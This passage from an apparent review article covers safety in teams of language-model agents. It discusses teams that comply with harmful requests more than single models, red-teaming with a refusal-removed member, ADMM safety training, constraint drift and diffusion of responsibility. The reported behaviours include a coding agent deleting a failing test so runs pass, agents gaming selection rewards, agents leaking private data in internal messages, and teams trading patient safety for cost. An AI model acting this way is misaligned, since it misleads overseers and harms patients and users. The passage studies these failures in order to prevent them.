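The size of this effect depends on how a benchmark defines success. The StrongREJECT figures count any answer that complies with the request. HarmBench's classifier counts only harmful final answers, and by that measure the rate rose only from 17.0% to 17.6% for the chain and 19.5% for the hierarchy, which is one and four more harmful answers out of 159 prompts. The teams also refused fewer harmless requests (6.8% and 5.6%, against 12.8% for the model alone). So working in a team mainly made the model less likely to refuse. The instructions may be partly responsible, since they require the solver to commit to a specific answer and the verifier to check things like method, units and rounding.

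Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams on ten consulting and two software tasks in which business goals conflict with ethics. On the consulting tasks, a single Claude Opus 4.1 agent scored 2.92 points higher than a team on a seven-point ethics scale. The gap was still 2.27 points after they removed all refusals, so refusals don't explain most of it. People who rated 74 of the proposals also found the teams' proposals less ethical. With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly vanished in consulting and one software task but stayed the same in the other. Two GPT models mostly showed no gap. Combining aligned models doesn't always make them less safe, but testing one model on its own can't rule that out.

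Chen and colleagues also replaced one member of each team with a version of Qwen3-8B that no longer refuses. With an unaligned solver, the chain's attack success rate on HarmBench was 42.8%, but with any other unaligned member it was at most 20.8%. The hierarchy was most vulnerable to an unaligned synthesiser, which gave an attack success rate of 52.8%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences mean little. A developer may not know which member is unaligned, so Chen and colleagues train them all.

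### Separate copies that have to agree

Central training gathers every model's messages, rewards and parameters in one place. As with the robot teams, this may be impossible when the models have different owners. Chen and colleagues instead use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), the subject of the monograph by Boyd and colleagues cited in the first section.

Each role trains its own copy of a small adapter, a set of extra parameters added to the fixed language model. All the copies have to agree:

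minimise f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ) subject to xᵢ = z for every role i

Here xᵢ is role i's copy, fᵢ is its training loss and z is the shared version that the team uses. Dual decomposition would put a multiplier yᵢ on each agreement condition. ADMM also adds a squared penalty, like the damping in the first section, with a strength of ρ:

fᵢ(xᵢ) + yᵢ·(xᵢ − z) + (ρ/2)·(xᵢ − z)²

In the circuit example, damping tied the two machines together. Here each role's penalty contains only its own copy and z, so the roles can still train separately while z is fixed. Writing uᵢ for yᵢ/ρ combines the last two terms into one square, plus a term that doesn't affect the choice of xᵢ. Each round then has three steps:

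1. xᵢ ← the x that minimises fᵢ(x) + (ρ/2)·(x − aᵢ)², where aᵢ = z − uᵢ
2. z ← the average of xᵢ + uᵢ over all roles
3. uᵢ ← uᵢ + xᵢ − z

The dual variable uᵢ is a running total of the differences between copy i and the shared version. If the copy is repeatedly below the shared version, uᵢ becomes negative, which raises the target aᵢ for the next round. Unlike the multiplier on a safety limit, uᵢ can be negative because a copy can be above or below the shared version.

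Suppose there are two roles and the adapter is a single number. The first role's loss is x², so it prefers 0. The second role's loss is 3(x − 8)², so it prefers 8. The total loss is lowest at 6, closer to 8 because the second role's loss rises three times as steeply. With ρ = 2, step 1 gives x₁ = a₁/2 and x₂ = (24 + a₂)/4. Starting with z and both dual variables at zero, the first two rounds are:

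| Round | a₁ | a₂ | x₁ | x₂ | z | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Limit | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | −6 | 6 |

In round 1, the first copy ends 3 below the average and the second 3 above it. The dual variables carry this disagreement into round 2, where the first role's target is 6 instead of 3. Each later round halves the distance between z and 6.

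If the roles only averaged their copies, with the dual variables fixed at zero, z would settle at 4.8. In every round after that, the first role would lower its copy to 2.4, the second would raise its copy to 7.2, and the average would again be 4.8.

The example is convex, but a language model's loss isn't. Each role also takes only 16 gradient steps per round instead of solving step 1 exactly. Chen and colleagues don't prove that their version converges, but in the run they plot, both the losses and the disagreement fell over 24 rounds.

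### Where safety enters

The method enforces only one constraint, agreement between copies, which has no direct connection with harm. The adapters in an untrained team agree perfectly, yet the untrained chain complied with more than 80% of the StrongREJECT requests.

Safety is part of the reward. On a harmful request, a role earns 1 if the team's final answer is safe and its own message is harmless. On a harmless question, it earns 1 if the final answer is correct and its own message isn't a refusal. Otherwise it earns 0. The team attempts each prompt up to eight times, and DPO trains each role to prefer its messages from rewarded attempts. Like WaltzRL, the method sets no limit on attack success and uses no multiplier.

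The roles' losses also depend on one another. The decider's answer depends on the solver's message, and therefore on the solver's parameters. But during an update, each role treats the messages it received as fixed text, so the decider's loss can't show how the solver should have written its message. The solver learns about its effect on later roles only from the reward for the final answer. This reward is a crude signal because both roles earn 0 when the solver writes a harmless message and the decider then writes a harmful answer.

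### Results with and without an unaligned member

Chen and colleagues trained each team on 380 harmful prompts and 300 exam questions. Central training used the same data and losses. The table shows attack success on HarmBench and the refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that can look dangerous.

| Team | Attacks: untrained | Attacks: central | Attacks: ADMM | Refusals: untrained | Refusals: central | Refusals: ADMM |
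|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 17.61% | 9.43% | 10.69% | 6.8% | 7.6% | 8.8% |
| Chain, unaligned solver | 42.77% | 25.79% | 25.16% | 6.4% | 11.2% | 10.4% |
| Hierarchy | 19.50% | 18.24% | 17.61% | 5.6% | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| Hierarchy, unaligned synthesiser | 52.83% | 25.16% | 26.42% | 8.4% | 15.2% | 13.6% |

In every row, teams trained with ADMM and teams trained centrally differed by at most two in the number of HarmBench prompts they answered harmfully. The ADMM teams scored within 0.4 percentage points of the untrained teams on a mathematics test. But even after training, both teams with an unaligned member gave harmful answers more often than the single aligned model, which did so on 17.0% of prompts.

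Training barely helped the hierarchy without an unaligned member. Harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 31 to 28, and the team still complied with 78.9% of StrongREJECT requests. Surprisingly, the hierarchy with an unaligned synthesiser complied with only 44.1% after training. One possible reason is that training discards a prompt if every attempt earns the same reward, so a team that already handles most of the training prompts safely would have few examples to learn from. The gain was also small in a chain of three with an unaligned solver, where ADMM reduced attack success by 3.1 percentage points and central training by 5.0.

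Over-refusal rose in three of the four teams, most in the two with an unaligned member. The training data may explain this, because its harmless examples were ordinary exam questions rather than the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests found in XSTest and in WaltzRL's training data. Even so, only the last team in the table refused more often than the single model.

Chen and colleagues removed the dual variables from ADMM, then the averaging as well, to see which parts matter. The table shows attack success on HarmBench for the teams with an unaligned member.

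| Training | Chain | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.77% | 52.83% |
| Each role alone, no communication | 41.51% | 34.59% |
| Averaging without dual variables | 42.14% | 37.11% |
| ADMM | 25.16% | 26.42% |
| Central training | 25.79% | 25.16% |

In the chain, training without communication prevented two harmful answers and averaging alone prevented one, while full ADMM prevented 28. This is strong evidence that the dual variables help, though the table doesn't show how much the results vary across repeated training runs. Averaging's weak result is surprising because averaging alone covered most of the distance in the two-number example. Chen and colleagues don't explain why it prevented so few harmful answers here.

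The averaging doesn't need a central computer either. In a chain of eight models, each exchanged parameters with only two neighbours. Making two exchanges per round instead of one reduced attack success from 8.18% to 4.84%, and further exchanges added little.

These tests do not fully represent a team owned by several organisations. Every member used the same architecture and adapter design, so the copies could be averaged. The unaligned member also took part honestly in training. A hostile owner could send altered parameters to be averaged into everyone's copy, and Chen and colleagues did not test this.

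### Local rewards for the whole system's goal

Many AI systems combine parts that can't share parameters, such as a language model, a search tool and a setting for how many documents to retrieve. *OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) coordinates such parts by learning a separate reward function for each one, which predicts how much that part's output will help the whole system.

Suppose one component rewrites a user's question as a search query. Optimas samples two queries for the same question and runs the rest of the system several times with each. If the final answers score 0.7 on average with the first query and 0.4 with the second, the component's local reward function learns to rank the first higher. Everything before the component stays the same, so this comparison isolates its contribution better than a single reward for a whole run. The component can then train on its local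 reward, which takes far fewer runs of the full system.

Components learn whatever behavior earns reward. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) warns that if only the agent whose output is selected gets the reward, agents learn to get selected rather than to help the system succeed.

A change to one component can make the other components' local rewards inaccurate. Optimas therefore updates one component at a time, keeps the change only if the whole system improves on a small validation set, and then refreshes the local rewards with new comparisons. Under some assumptions, this process ends when no change to a single component would improve the system. A better system may still exist, but reaching it could require changing several components together, as with the two robots that both turned left and couldn't improve by switching alone.

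On five systems, for tasks such as medical questions and programming, Optimas beat the best alternative by an average of 11.92% in relative terms. Its local rewards ranked 78% of pairs correctly on average, compared with about 50% for a language model judging the outputs. A local reward that is wrong about a fifth of the time could easily make a component worse, so the check on the whole system is important.

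Optimas has no safety constraint, which is typical of the field. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 26 methods and defines the general goal as the highest average performance score. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers could add safety objectives but don't test any. One option would be to reject any change that pushes a measured harm over its limit, although a small validation set would miss rare harms.

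### Constraints lost before training

All these methods assume that the reward or cost reflects the safety requirement. In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that a team of agents can lose the requirement before any reward is used in training, which they call constraint drift.

For example, a user tells a team of coding agents not to delete files outside one folder. An agent summarises the task for a colleague as "clean up irrelevant files", and the colleague deletes a failing test. The remaining tests pass, so the run earns a high reward. A multiplier can't correct this, because the measured violation is zero.

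Constraints can weaken when an agent leaves one out of its memory, passes on more authority than it received, or sends private data to another agent. They can also weaken when the system fails to record why it allowed an action, or when training rewards agents for ignoring a rule that hinders them.

Li and colleagues measured leaks of private data in 4,979 recorded runs from healthcare, finance, law and business. Private information appeared in the final output of 27.2% of runs and in the internal messages of 68.8%. Filtering only the final output reduced leaks there to 2.9%, but the share of runs with a leak anywhere barely changed, from 68.9% to 68.8%. Checking messages and shared memory as well reduced that share to 5.7%. Chen and colleagues' reward covers each role's own message, whereas the reward in WaltzRL depends on the answers.

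Li and colleagues propose storing each critical constraint as a signed record outside the agents' memories, and checking that record before any action that could violate the constraint. In training, only runs that satisfy the constraints would be compared on usefulness, so a better result could never compensate for a violation.

The evidence for this proposal is limited. The agents were recorded, so they couldn't react to having their messages censored, and the test covered only data leaks and record-keeping. Li and colleagues searched for a filtering policy on the same recordings, but didn't train any agents. The policy they found kept all the permitted information, and 98.3% of test runs met the privacy rule. They acknowledge that many instructions, such as "be careful with this data", are too vague to check automatically, and that a checker can miss an action's side effects.

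### Diffusion of responsibility

A constraint can also fail even when every agent has received it. People in a group are sometimes less likely to act on a problem than a person alone, because each leaves it to the others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this explains why teams of Claude models behave less safely than single agents.

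In one of Shen and colleagues' software tasks, agents build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. The agents can't meet both goals, so they have to choose between safety and cost. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, so catching the required 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients costs at least $1,445 per patient.

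A team of one manager and eight programmers caught fewer cases than a single agent. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, 35 or 36 for two Opus models, and about 1 and 5 for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A team's safety on one task therefore poorly predicts its safety on another.

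Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. In a regression across the models, single agents scored 24.1 percentage points higher on safety than teams. Controlling for the three behaviours reduced the difference to 3.9 points.

This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because runs with more testing may have differed in other ways. The model reading the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, though it had to quote evidence for each judgement. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

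Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap by changing the teams' instructions and structure. Reviews didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had to consider the safety of the whole system, and telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for it didn't either. The best results came from giving one programmer responsibility for the whole system's safety, with permission to change anyone's code, and having the manager write down the safety requirements first. On the sepsis task, this combination raised the safety score by 31.8 points over an ordinary team. The safety lead alone added 26.4 points, and the written requirements alone added 15.2.

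Chen and colleagues use a reward that makes every role responsible for the final answer. Srinivasan and colleagues tried something similar by giving an instruction to every programmer, which didn't reliably help. But they didn't train any models, and rewards may work differently from instructions. A natural next test would be to train one member as a safety lead.

Accountability measures can also backfire. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) reports tests in which one model hands parts of a task to others. A measure called accountability tracing reduced harmful delegation by a DeepSeek model from 65.3% to 6.1%, but with GPT-5 it raised the share of harmful tasks that the team carried out in full from 36.7% to 53.1%.
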